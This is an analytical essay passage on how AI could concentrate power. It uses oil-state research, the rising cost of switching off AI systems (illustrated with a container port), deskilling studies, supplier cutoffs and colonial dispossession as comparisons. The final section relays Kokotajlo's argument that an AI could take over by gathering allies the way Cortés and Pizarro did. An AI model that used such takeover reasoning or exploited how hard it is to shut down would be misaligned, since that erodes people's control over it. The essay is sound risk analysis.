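Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use the comparison with rentier states to argue that governments should start taxing AI use before they lose their reason to look after citizens. They write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty despite their countries' oil. This is wrong about Oman, where living standards have improved enormously since the country began earning money from oil.

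The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s. Each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades, and each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle took the oil money.

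Neither ruler needed to tax the public, so taxes can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog attribute it to whether the ruler feared revolt. The sultan of Oman faced an armed rebellion when he took power in 1970, and spending on the public was one way to keep it. This explanation fits most of the Gulf monarchies. But if AI surveillance and weapons made revolt hopeless, autocrats would lose the fear that seems to have helped Omanis.

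Generous payments can also make people more dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if citizens live mainly on money from the state, it gains economic leverage over them at the same time as they lose their leverage over it. A family whose only income is a monthly government payment has few alternatives if the government threatens to stop paying.

### What the evidence on oil shows

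Most oil-rich governments in the Middle East have never been democratic, but the reason could be the region's history or culture rather than oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross therefore compared 113 states from around the world between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy) and tested whether oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted the score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, the state's earlier score and membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

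Raising oil exports by one standard deviation, a measure of how much countries differ, lowered the score by 0.49 points. A state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports equaled about 45% of the economy, would lose 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This difference supports the rentier theory, because farming employs many people and most of its revenue goes to private sellers rather than the state.

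Oil did less harm in richer countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field worth $10 billion a year. The country's score would fall by 0.93 if its average income had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

The evidence on how oil hinders democracy is weaker. States that got more of their revenue from ordinary taxes were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Controlling for military spending reduced it by 6%. Ross also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that harsh taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

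This test is even less informative about AI, because Ross's measure groups taxes on company profits with taxes on wages as ordinary taxes. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would look like a normal tax-funded state, so the study can't be used to judge whether such a state would stay accountable to its people.

Another weakness is that countries with oil may differ from the rest in ways the study didn't measure. When Ross tried to account for this by comparing each country only with itself at other times, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

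Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, extended this approach with data going back to 1800. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries they tracked, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They objected that Haber and Menaldo had tracked these countries without a comparison group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil became much more so. The oil states' gains therefore don't necessarily mean that oil helped them democratize.

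They also argued that most of the two centuries of data were irrelevant. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, this raised governments' share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

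The timing of democratic transitions fits this explanation. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the others were five times as likely to become democratic. They also found the post-1980 effect of oil when they compared each country with itself over time.

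But the effect is fairly small. On a scale from 0 to 100, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score over five years by 1 point if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Oil explained only about 3% of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984. Andersen and Ross think that oil money helped autocrats survive the wave of democratization in the 1980s and 1990s, but concede they can't prove that the takeovers of the oil industry were the reason.

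This is fairly good evidence that oil money that goes to the government helps autocrats stay in power, but much weaker evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found that resource windfalls had no effect on the political system of countries that were already democracies.

### Norway, Botswana and Alaska

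Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When companies found oil there in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption and an effective civil service. Oil now provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and Norway has saved more than $300,000 per resident in a public fund. This suggests that strong institutions protect a country if they exist before the oil money arrives.

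Botswana shows that a democracy doesn't need to be old to survive mineral wealth. In the mid-1990s, minerals, mainly diamonds, made up a larger share of its economy than in any other country on Ross's list. But Botswana became independent only in 1966, when it was one of the poorest countries in the world, and prospectors found its first large diamond deposit a year later. It has held competitive elections since independence. One party won all of them until 2024, so for 58 years nobody could be sure that it would give up power if it lost. It did give up power after losing that year.

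Alaska had the advantage of belonging to a larger democracy, with federal courts and elections that didn't depend on its oil. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018, Alaskans elected a governor who had promised larger payments. A dividend gives every voter a reason to defend it, but its security depends on how much power voters have over the government.

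These cases are evidence that a government with another source of income doesn't have to neglect its people. But they don't show what happens when a government barely needs its people. Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and all three places needed human officials, police and workers throughout.

### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Oil frees a government from much of its need for taxes, but the government still needs its people in most other ways. Full automation could remove nearly all of those needs, so the history of oil may make AI look safer than it is. It may also make AI look more dangerous than it is, because the countries that lead in AI are mostly rich and, apart from China, mostly democratic, and the studies found the least harm in countries like these.

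Another difference is that private companies own most of the leading AI systems. Oil seems to have strengthened autocrats only after their governments took the profits from foreign companies. If AI companies kept most of their profits, governments would need taxes from people for longer. In 2022, taxes on corporate profits supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, so most of these governments are still far from resembling oil states.

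But a government that wants to support people whose wages have collapsed may not have the money if it can't tax AI effectively. Irwin and colleagues note that taxes on work are governments' largest source of revenue, and that multinational companies can move profits to low-tax countries. A country that imported its AI could end up with neither the wages nor the profits to tax.

The owners of AI companies could also become powerful enough to control the government. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the blogger nonplus (2026) thinks this is less likely than a political leader taking control. If superintelligent AI arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it, nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. About 8 of those percentage points come from leaders of AI companies acting alone. The share is this low mainly because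 a company would have to get past its own government, which could see the danger and stop it. Most of the remaining risk involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader who teams up with an AI company. Nonplus acknowledges that these numbers are largely gut feeling, but the reasoning behind the comparison is plausible as long as the government has the stronger police and army.

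Myerson expects AI to let fewer people control larger organizations, and warns that this could concentrate power around the world and undermine political institutions. Fewer administrators would also mean fewer people in a position to object to an order. Myerson thinks that societies should respond by strengthening the local foundations of these institutions, and that the leading countries need to be the most cautious because they will adopt AI first.

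Economists usually defend new technology by arguing that the winners gain more than the losers lose, so the winners could compensate them. Myerson points out that this argument is less persuasive if it is unclear whether the winners will do so. In the past, workers who lost out could press for compensation by striking or voting. If AI made strikes useless, workers would have to rely on their votes.

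Voting could become more or less effective. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue, but politicians rely on AI advice about which laws to pass and how to write them, so the result of an election changes little. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) also sees a more hopeful possibility, that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which currently takes time and expertise. This would help citizens choose a good government, but it wouldn't force a bad one to leave office.

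Voters start with a lot of formal power, which the subjects of most oil states never had. They can use it to make rules for AI while governments still depend on them. But a leader who loses an election leaves office partly because officials, soldiers and police would refuse to help the leader stay. If machines that obeyed only the leader did those jobs, losing an election might not be enough to remove the leader from office.

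## Systems that become too costly to switch off

Even a government that answers to its voters can't easily stop an AI system those voters can't do without. It may have formal control, which is the legal right to stop the system, but lack practical control, which is the ability to stop it and cope with the consequences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an organization can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

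### How a port could lose its off switch

Suppose a container port buys an AI system to plan which crane unloads which ship. At first, the port's planners check its plans each morning and could go back to their old software the same day.

The system works well, so the port redesigns its operations around it. The port accepts more ships, gives up the yard where it used to store containers during delays, and has trucking companies book their slots through the system. The planners still remember the old method, but it worked only for a smaller and slower port.

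Over the next few years the planners retire or find other jobs, and the port doesn't replace them, although it could. Other ports have switched too, so the company that made the old software goes out of business, and the port couldn't have prevented that on its own.

Suppose engineers at a port find a flaw that could let attackers take over the cranes. The port's director can shut the system down with one phone call. But nearby factories would run out of parts within a week, so the director leaves it running and hopes nobody exploits the flaw.

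Each step saved money, and a port that paid for idle planners would have lost customers to ports that didn't. Some professionals in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) had noticed a similar trade-off in their own jobs, where AI saved them time but their manual planning and checking got worse. One participant doubted that anyone could persuade a team that had become 15% faster to take precautions. Another asked what happens "when the AI fails and we've forgotten how to think".

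### What it costs to stop

Stopping a system is worthwhile only if

H > L × T

where H is the expected harm that stopping would avoid, L is the loss for each day without the system, and T is the number of days needed to restore an alternative. If the port loses $10 million a day and needs 90 days, stopping costs $900 million.

Both L and T grow as fallback capacity decays. The last column of the table shows how likely a $10 billion disaster would have to be for stopping to be worth the cost.

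| Stage | Loss per day | Days to restore an alternative | Cost of stopping | Probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old software still runs | $1 million | 5 | $5 million | 0.05% |
| The port has redesigned its work | $4 million | 30 | $120 million | 1.2% |
| The planners have left | $10 million | 90 | $900 million | 9% |
| The old supplier has closed | $10 million | 365 | $3.65 billion | 36.5% |

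In the first row, a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster is enough to justify stopping the system. In the last row, a director who weighs the consequences correctly will keep running a system with a one in three chance of causing a disaster. The system may be no more dangerous than it was on the first day.

The port may keep the system running even longer than this, because it pays the whole cost of stopping, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. If the port would bear only a tenth of the damage, in the third row it would stop only if the chance of disaster were above 90%.

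The calculation assumes an emergency. If the danger is not urgent, the port can build a replacement while the system keeps running, so it pays for the replacement but loses little trade. The daily loss may also shrink as people find workarounds, or continue after the port reopens because customers have permanently moved elsewhere.

Switching off a system may also prevent less harm than people expect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. When a component is stopped, other systems may already have acted on its outputs, or other copies may still be running. Extra copies are no use as a fallback if they all have the same flaw.

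The $900 million is also the most that a supplier could extract by credibly threatening to cut the port off for 90 days.

### Whether people lose their skills

How long it takes to restore an alternative depends partly on whether people can still do the work. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

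*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centers introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

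The drop may have had other causes. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload could explain the result. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, which suggests they mostly missed less dangerous ones.

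In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when a tool reliably does one part of a doctor's job, doctors may shift their attention to other parts. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

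Newer studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped, which is not a significant difference. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% without it, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was no better than the first. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in unaided detection at one Japanese hospital over three years.

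Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped completely. The loss of skill may therefore fade once the AI is gone, in which case it would do little to make the AI harder to switch off. But the experienced Norwegians hadn't found more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

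Randomized experiments show clearer effects, though on much simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and then took it away without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. But the AI group may have kept more of its weaker participants, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few early problems, and AI could solve those for them. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this and found a smaller gap, with 71% for the AI group and 77% for the others.

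Most of the second gap came from people who said they mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so this doesn't prove that asking for hints is harmless. Using a chatbot for fifteen minutes is also unlikely to make people forget how to do fractions. The AI users had practiced less and may have become less patient, especially since their pay didn't depend on their answers.

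A workforce can lose a skill even if no individual does, because experienced people retire and beginners may never learn it. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at debugging, and they did not work significantly faster. By contrast, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a study of 36,000 users of the programming site GitHub on the effects of losing access to ChatGPT. Experienced developers were about as productive as before, apart from small slowdowns in simple tasks such as debugging, and beginners wrote more and better code. But AI did far less of programmers' work at the time of that study than it does now.

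Aviation has the longest record of how relying on automation affects people's skills. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their manual flying skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. These are the skills they would need most if the automation failed. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) estimates that pilots lose about 0.2% of their ability a month and that people who navigate by GPS lose about 1%. At those rates, pilots would lose about 7% over three years and GPS users about 30%. The GPS figure is especially rough because it comes from a correlation rather than a measured decline.

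The evidence that experienced people lose skills quickly is weak. At the port, the planners' departure and the old supplier's closure probably matter more than anything the remaining staff forget.

### When suppliers cut customers off

A customer may also lose a system because its supplier withdraws it. Nayara Energy, an Indian company partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that it could no longer access its own data, even though it had paid for its licenses in full.

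Nayara sued in Delhi. The court issued a notice to Microsoft on July 28, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing (WorldECR, 2025). Nayara says the court disposed of the case in its favor, but Thyagarajan reports that the company withdrew its petition (*Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). Microsoft said it was still discussing the matter with the EU.

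Microsoft, an American company, applied European sanctions to Nayara, an Indian refinery, by cutting off its services because it had a Russian shareholder. Microsoft made no demands of Nayara. A customer can therefore lose a service over a dispute in which neither it nor its supplier is the main party. The cutoff was too short to show how long the refinery could have coped. Nayara reduced production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

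Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to communicate at the front. In February 2025, Reuters reported in *US could cut Ukraine's access to Starlink internet services over minerals, say sources* that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine didn't agree to a deal over its minerals. Musk denied the report. Starlink kept working, and Ukraine signed a revised deal in April. It is hard to tell how much the reported threat influenced Ukraine's decision, because Ukraine also needed American weapons and intelligence, which the United States withheld for about a week in March.

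AI companies have cut customers off too. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice, after reports that its rival OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a coding tool. Windsurf bought some access to Claude through other companies and offered its users a discount on a Google model. Anthropic restored direct access in July, after a different company had bought Windsurf. Windsurf could keep operating because other models did roughly the same job, whereas Ukraine had no other satellite network of similar size.

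Some customers now try to reduce their dependence before anyone threatens them. ServerNews' *Ирландия приостановила тендер с Microsoft на €1 млрд* (2026) reports that Ireland put off a contract with Microsoft worth about €1 billion during a debate about its reliance on American suppliers. *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) describes new tools that give customers more control over their encryption keys and let them run some systems while disconnected. These tools could help a customer in Nayara's position keep access to its data, though it would still need someone to supply updates and repairs.

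### How much businesses depend on AI today

Most businesses could still stop using AI without much trouble. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg reported in December 2026, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. These figures measure use rather than dependence, and a company that uses AI for one critical task may depend on it more than one whose staff all use it to write emails.

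The supply of AI is much more concentrated than its use. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest public models, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced chips that run such models. The largest data centers also have far more computing capacity than the rest. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

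Competing services can share a supplier that their customers have never heard of. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) reports that an outage at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world in November 2025. A second chatbot was a useful backup only if it didn't also rely on Cloudflare.

### Competition and downloadable models

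People can depend on AI without depending on any one supplier. If several companies sell similar models, a customer can leave one that raises its prices or makes demands, as Windsurf partly did. Anyone can also download some models and run them on their own computers. The developer can't switch off a downloaded copy, so it has much less power over that copy's users. The best downloadable models are some months behind the strongest ones, but they may be good enough for a port that only needs to schedule cranes.

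Most of the best downloadable models are Chinese, and American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted them. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). If the chairs are right, a model can be hard to give up even when being able to download it protects a company from its supplier.

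The estimate is probably too high for a company that only sends questions to a model and could send them to another. It is more plausible for a company that has retrained a model on its own data, built products around the model's quirks and lost track of where it runs. It is also more plausible for a whole economy, where thousands of companies would have to find every copy.

A downloaded model still needs chips and electricity, so some of the dependence shifts from the model's developer to whoever supplies the computing power. A company that owns its chips can keep using them for years after its supplier stops selling to it, but one that rents them can lose access overnight. China is building a partly separate supply of chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says Huawei's chips already handle much of the traffic for one of its models. This gives some customers another option, but Huawei makes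 far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia.

Competition protects customers well in a dispute with one supplier, but poorly in a dispute with a government that all the suppliers have to obey. If Nayara had tried to move to Google or Amazon, it would have been dealing with another American company that does business in Europe and has the same reason to comply with European sanctions.

Even a perfectly competitive market wouldn't restore the ability to do without AI. A village with ten rival water sellers doesn't depend on any one of them, but it still has to buy water. Ports could switch models if engineers found a dangerous flaw in one, but if the flaw affected every advanced model, all the ports would need human planners in the same week, and there would be far too few. The 90 days in the example are based on one port looking for help while the others operate as normal.

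## How conquered peoples lost their land and livelihood

Dependence on a supplier and military defeat each make the other more likely. Colonial powers combined trade, debt and armies so often that it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Disease and local allies also helped them, to very different degrees in North America, Bengal, Mexico and Peru.

### How much land Native Americans lost

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compared the land where tribes lived in the earliest records with the land they hold today in what is now the contiguous United States. The total area fell from about 7 million square kilometers to 427,000, a loss of 93.9%. About 42% of the tribes now have no land that the federal or a state government recognizes. Those that still have land hold an average of 2.6% of their earlier area, and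 half of them hold 0.4% or less.

These figures are rough. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county as a tribe's historical land if the tribe had any territory there, but used exact boundaries for present-day land, which exaggerates the loss. But the old records leave out some land, and the present-day total includes large parts of Oklahoma where most of the land belongs to other people, both of which understate the loss. Even if the true historical area was only half as large, tribes would still have lost about 88% of it.

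Many tribes also ended up far from their historical lands. Their present lands get 23% less rain and have about two more days a year above 100°F. They are also lower and less rugged, which may make them easier to farm, but they are 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas basins. Much of the removal took place before anyone drilled for oil, so officials can't have been keeping oil from the tribes on purpose, but people who lose land early also lose whatever later proves valuable about it.

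Private ownership didn't stop the losses. After an 1887 law divided many reservations into private plots, tribes lost about 90 million acres, by the usual estimate. That is about 5% of their original land, but nearly as much as they hold today.

### Jefferson's plan to turn debts into land

President Thomas Jefferson wrote privately to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, about using debt to get Native Americans to give up land (*To Governor William H. Harrison Washington, February 27, 1803*). The federal government ran trading posts that sold goods to Native Americans. Jefferson wanted "good and influential individuals" among them to run up debts there because, he wrote, when people owe more than they can pay, "they become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands".

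The plan relied on people having few alternatives. Game was already becoming scarce, so tribes could no longer live by hunting alone. Jefferson wanted them to take up farming, expecting that they would then see their forests as useless and trade them for supplies. Government trading posts would sell at cost, which private traders couldn't afford to do, so the traders would leave. The tribes would get low prices at first, but they would then depend on a single supplier that wanted their land.

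France was about to take over New Orleans, and Jefferson also worried that tribes would resist selling land if they hoped for French protection. He therefore told Harrison to buy quickly. About two months later, France sold its whole Louisiana territory to the United States, ending their hope of French protection.

A threat of force backed the trade. Jefferson thought the tribes must see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them". If a tribe attacked, he thought the United States should seize all its land and drive it across the Mississippi as an example to others.

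Harrison was to keep the letter secret, especially from the tribes, but they could already see that they were losing land. A month earlier, in *Jefferson's Confidential Letter to Congress*, the president had reported that the tribes were "growing more and more uneasy" about it, even though they had sold the land voluntarily.

Debts led to land sales. In 1805 the Choctaw gave up about four million acres in what is now Mississippi and Alabama for $50,500, plus $3,000 a year in goods. Of the $50,500, $48,000 was mainly for debts to merchants. The initial payment came to little more than a cent an acre, when the government charged settlers at least $2 an acre for public land. The main creditor was a private British trading firm, so the debts helped Jefferson acquire land even though his government's trading posts hadn't created most of them.

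Debt made the early sales of Choctaw land cheap and fairly peaceful, but the U.S. government relied on threats to get the land the Choctaw refused to sell. The Choctaw had fought on the American side in the wars of 1812 to 1815, but in 1830 Congress authorized the president to move eastern tribes across the Mississippi. Federal negotiators told the Choctaw that the government wouldn't protect them from the state of Mississippi if they stayed. They signed away the rest of their land in the east, and thousands of them died during the removal.

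### The destruction of the bison

On the Great Plains, many nations depended on bison for food, clothing, shelter and tools. In treaties of 1867 and 1868, several of them gave up large territories, and in return the United States promised to protect their exclusive right to hunt the herds. In 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a profitable way to turn bison hides into leather. Hunters poured into the region and shipped about a million hides to Britain and France in 1875 alone. By 1883 the wild herds were almost gone.

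The government didn't enforce its promises. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2023) reports that army commanders believed people would settle on reservations only once the bison were gone, and that generals encouraged their soldiers to kill the animals. The army also subjugated the Cheyennes, Kiowas and Comanches by force in 1874 and 1875, while hunters were wiping out the southern herd, according to American Heritage's *Prelude To War* (2026). In the best-known attack, at Palo Duro Canyon in Texas, soldiers killed few people but burned the tribes' winter supplies and shot more than a thousand of their horses. Most of those who escaped surrendered within months because they couldn't get through the winter.

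Without bison, people, including the Lakota, relied on government rations. After prospectors found gold in the Black Hills, which a treaty had reserved for the Lakota, Congress refused in 1876 to pay for any more rations until the Lakota gave up the hills. The treaty required the consent of three-quarters of the adult men for any sale, but only about a tenth signed. Congress took the land anyway in 1877. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed compensation, but the Lakota have refused the money because they want the land.

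Feir and colleagues estimated the lasting harm from the loss of the bison. They used the heights of nearly 9,000 Native Americans, which a team led by the anthropologist Franz Boas had measured around 1890 to 1903. Children who go hungry tend to grow up shorter, so height is a rough record of how well people ate. The study compared nations that had relied on bison and lived in the region of the rapid slaughter with nations that had never relied on bison:

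effect = (change in height in bison nations) − (change in height in other nations)

Subtracting the change in height among the other nations from the change among the bison nations removes the effect of anything that harmed both groups equally, such as hardships common to all reservations. Before the slaughter, people in the bison nations were about 2.7 centimeters taller than people in the other nations. Among people born after 1886, by which time even dried bison meat would have run out, this advantage had shrunk by 2 to 3 centimeters and was nearly gone.

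This method assumes that, without the slaughter, heights in the two groups would have changed in parallel. They had done so fairly closely before it, which supports the result. But Boas's team could measure only survivors, and more children died in the bison nations. If the children who died would have been short, the true loss of height was larger than the estimate.

Other records also show severe harm. In the early 20th century, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in the bison nations than in the other nations, and men were 19 points less likely to report an occupation. From 1945 to 2019, income per person was about 25% lower in the bison nations, with no sign of the gap closing. The income comparison is weaker evidence than the heights because there are no income figures from before the slaughter. But the gap remained when Feir and colleagues accounted for farmland, past wars,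 railways and several government policies.

Recovery was probably slow partly because people couldn't easily find other ways to make a living. They generally needed an official's permission to leave the reservation, and officials pushed them into farming, though many had little experience of it. Ranching would have suited them better, but officials resisted it and few people could borrow money to buy cattle. Nations with better access to banks in 1870 later closed more of the income gap. Losing a resource therefore does more lasting damage if people have also lost the freedom and money to replace it.

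Disease had weakened the Plains nations before the bison were slaughtered. Estimates of the share of their people it killed between 1774 and 1839 range from about 20% to 60%. But the other nations in the study had also suffered from disease and lost land, so the study's figures mostly measure the extra harm from losing the bison. They don't show whether the United States could have taken the Plains without the slaughter. It probably could have, given its numbers and weapons, but the war would have lasted longer.

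### How the East India Company came to rule Bengal

The English East India Company began in Bengal as a buyer of cotton and silk cloth, which it paid for mostly in silver. Bengal was one of the richest provinces of the declining Mughal empire. In 1717 the emperor exempted the Company from customs duties in return for 3,000 rupees a year. Its employees also used the exemption for their private trade, which cost Bengal's ruler, the nawab, a good deal of revenue.

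The Company had a fort in Calcutta and a private army, which it had enlarged during wars with its French rival in southern India. In 1756 a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, told the Company to stop strengthening the fort, and captured Calcutta when it refused. He had recognized the danger, but some powerful people in Bengal saw the Company as useful. After the Company's commander, Robert Clive, retook the city, Bengal's leading bankers, a general named Mir Jafar and others agreed to help him replace the nawab.

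In June 1757, Clive's army of about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, met the nawab's army of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey. Most of the nawab's army stood aside because its commanders were in the plot. Mir Jafar became nawab and promised payments to the Company and its officers. The Company gained about £2.5 million and Clive received £234,000.

Mir Jafar couldn't keep up the payments, so in 1760 the Company replaced him with Mir Qasim, who gave it the revenue of three districts. But Mir Qasim also built up his own army, and in 1763 he abolished internal customs duties for everyone, so that the Company's traders no longer had an advantage over Indian merchants. War broke out, and at Buxar in 1764 the Company defeated the combined forces of Mir Qasim, the neighboring ruler of Awadh and the emperor. The emperor then granted the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa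 from 1765, for a fixed payment of 2.6 million rupees a year.

The Company could now buy Bengal's cloth with Bengal's own taxes, so it almost stopped bringing in silver. Revenue from Bengal also paid for wars in southern and western India. By the early 19th century the Company had well over 150,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. Conquered land brought in more revenue, which paid for more soldiers. Some rulers hired the Company's troops for protection and then lost territory when they fell behind on the payments. The ruler of Awadh gave up about half his land this way in 1801.

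Ordinary people had little protection from their new ruler. The Company's agents could force weavers to sell cloth below the market price, because no independent government was left to stop them. When drought led to famine in 1769 and 1770, the Company kept collecting taxes, and it took in more in 1771 than in 1768. Warren Hastings, who became governor soon afterwards, thought a third of Bengal's people had died, though many historians now think the number was lower.

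The Company took control of Bengal through arms and an alliance with the nawab's enemies. Disease gave it no advantage, and trade alone wasn't enough because Bengal could also sell cloth to Dutch, French and Asian merchants. The worst exploitation began only after the Company's army had won, as Ritschl also found for Nazi Germany. But through trade the Company had paid for the fort, met the bankers and gained a reason to keep soldiers in Bengal. Without decades of trade, it would have had no army nearby and no allies to invite it in.

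### Cortés and Pizarro

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquests in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to argue that an AI system could take over without first becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and two years later he had helped destroy the capital of the Aztec empire, which ruled several million people. Francisco Pizarro invaded the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Spaniards had better weapons and armor, but their opponents still killed some of them. Kokotajlo thinks they won through a modest technological advantage and greater skill in strategy and diplomacy, probably because Spaniards had more experience of invading unfamiliar societies.

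In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process" of convincing people to obey. Each victory attracts allies for the next battle, so an invader doesn't have to beat everyone at once. Cortés began the final attack on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous warriors.

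Commenters objected that European diseases were mostly responsible for the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, an invader who would have faced odds of 10,000 to one still faced 1,000 to one. The critics answered that when 90% of its people die, a society loses far more than 90% of its strength, because too few people are left to give orders or carry them out.

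Both sides of this exchange probably exaggerate how many people had died by the time of the conquests. Population losses of around 90% took many decades and several epidemics. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had already entered Tenochtitlan, and killed his allies as well as his enemies. Disease had a larger effect before the fighting in Peru than it did in Mexico. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war. Pizarro captured the winner, Atahualpa, who had come to meet him with a largely unarmed escort.

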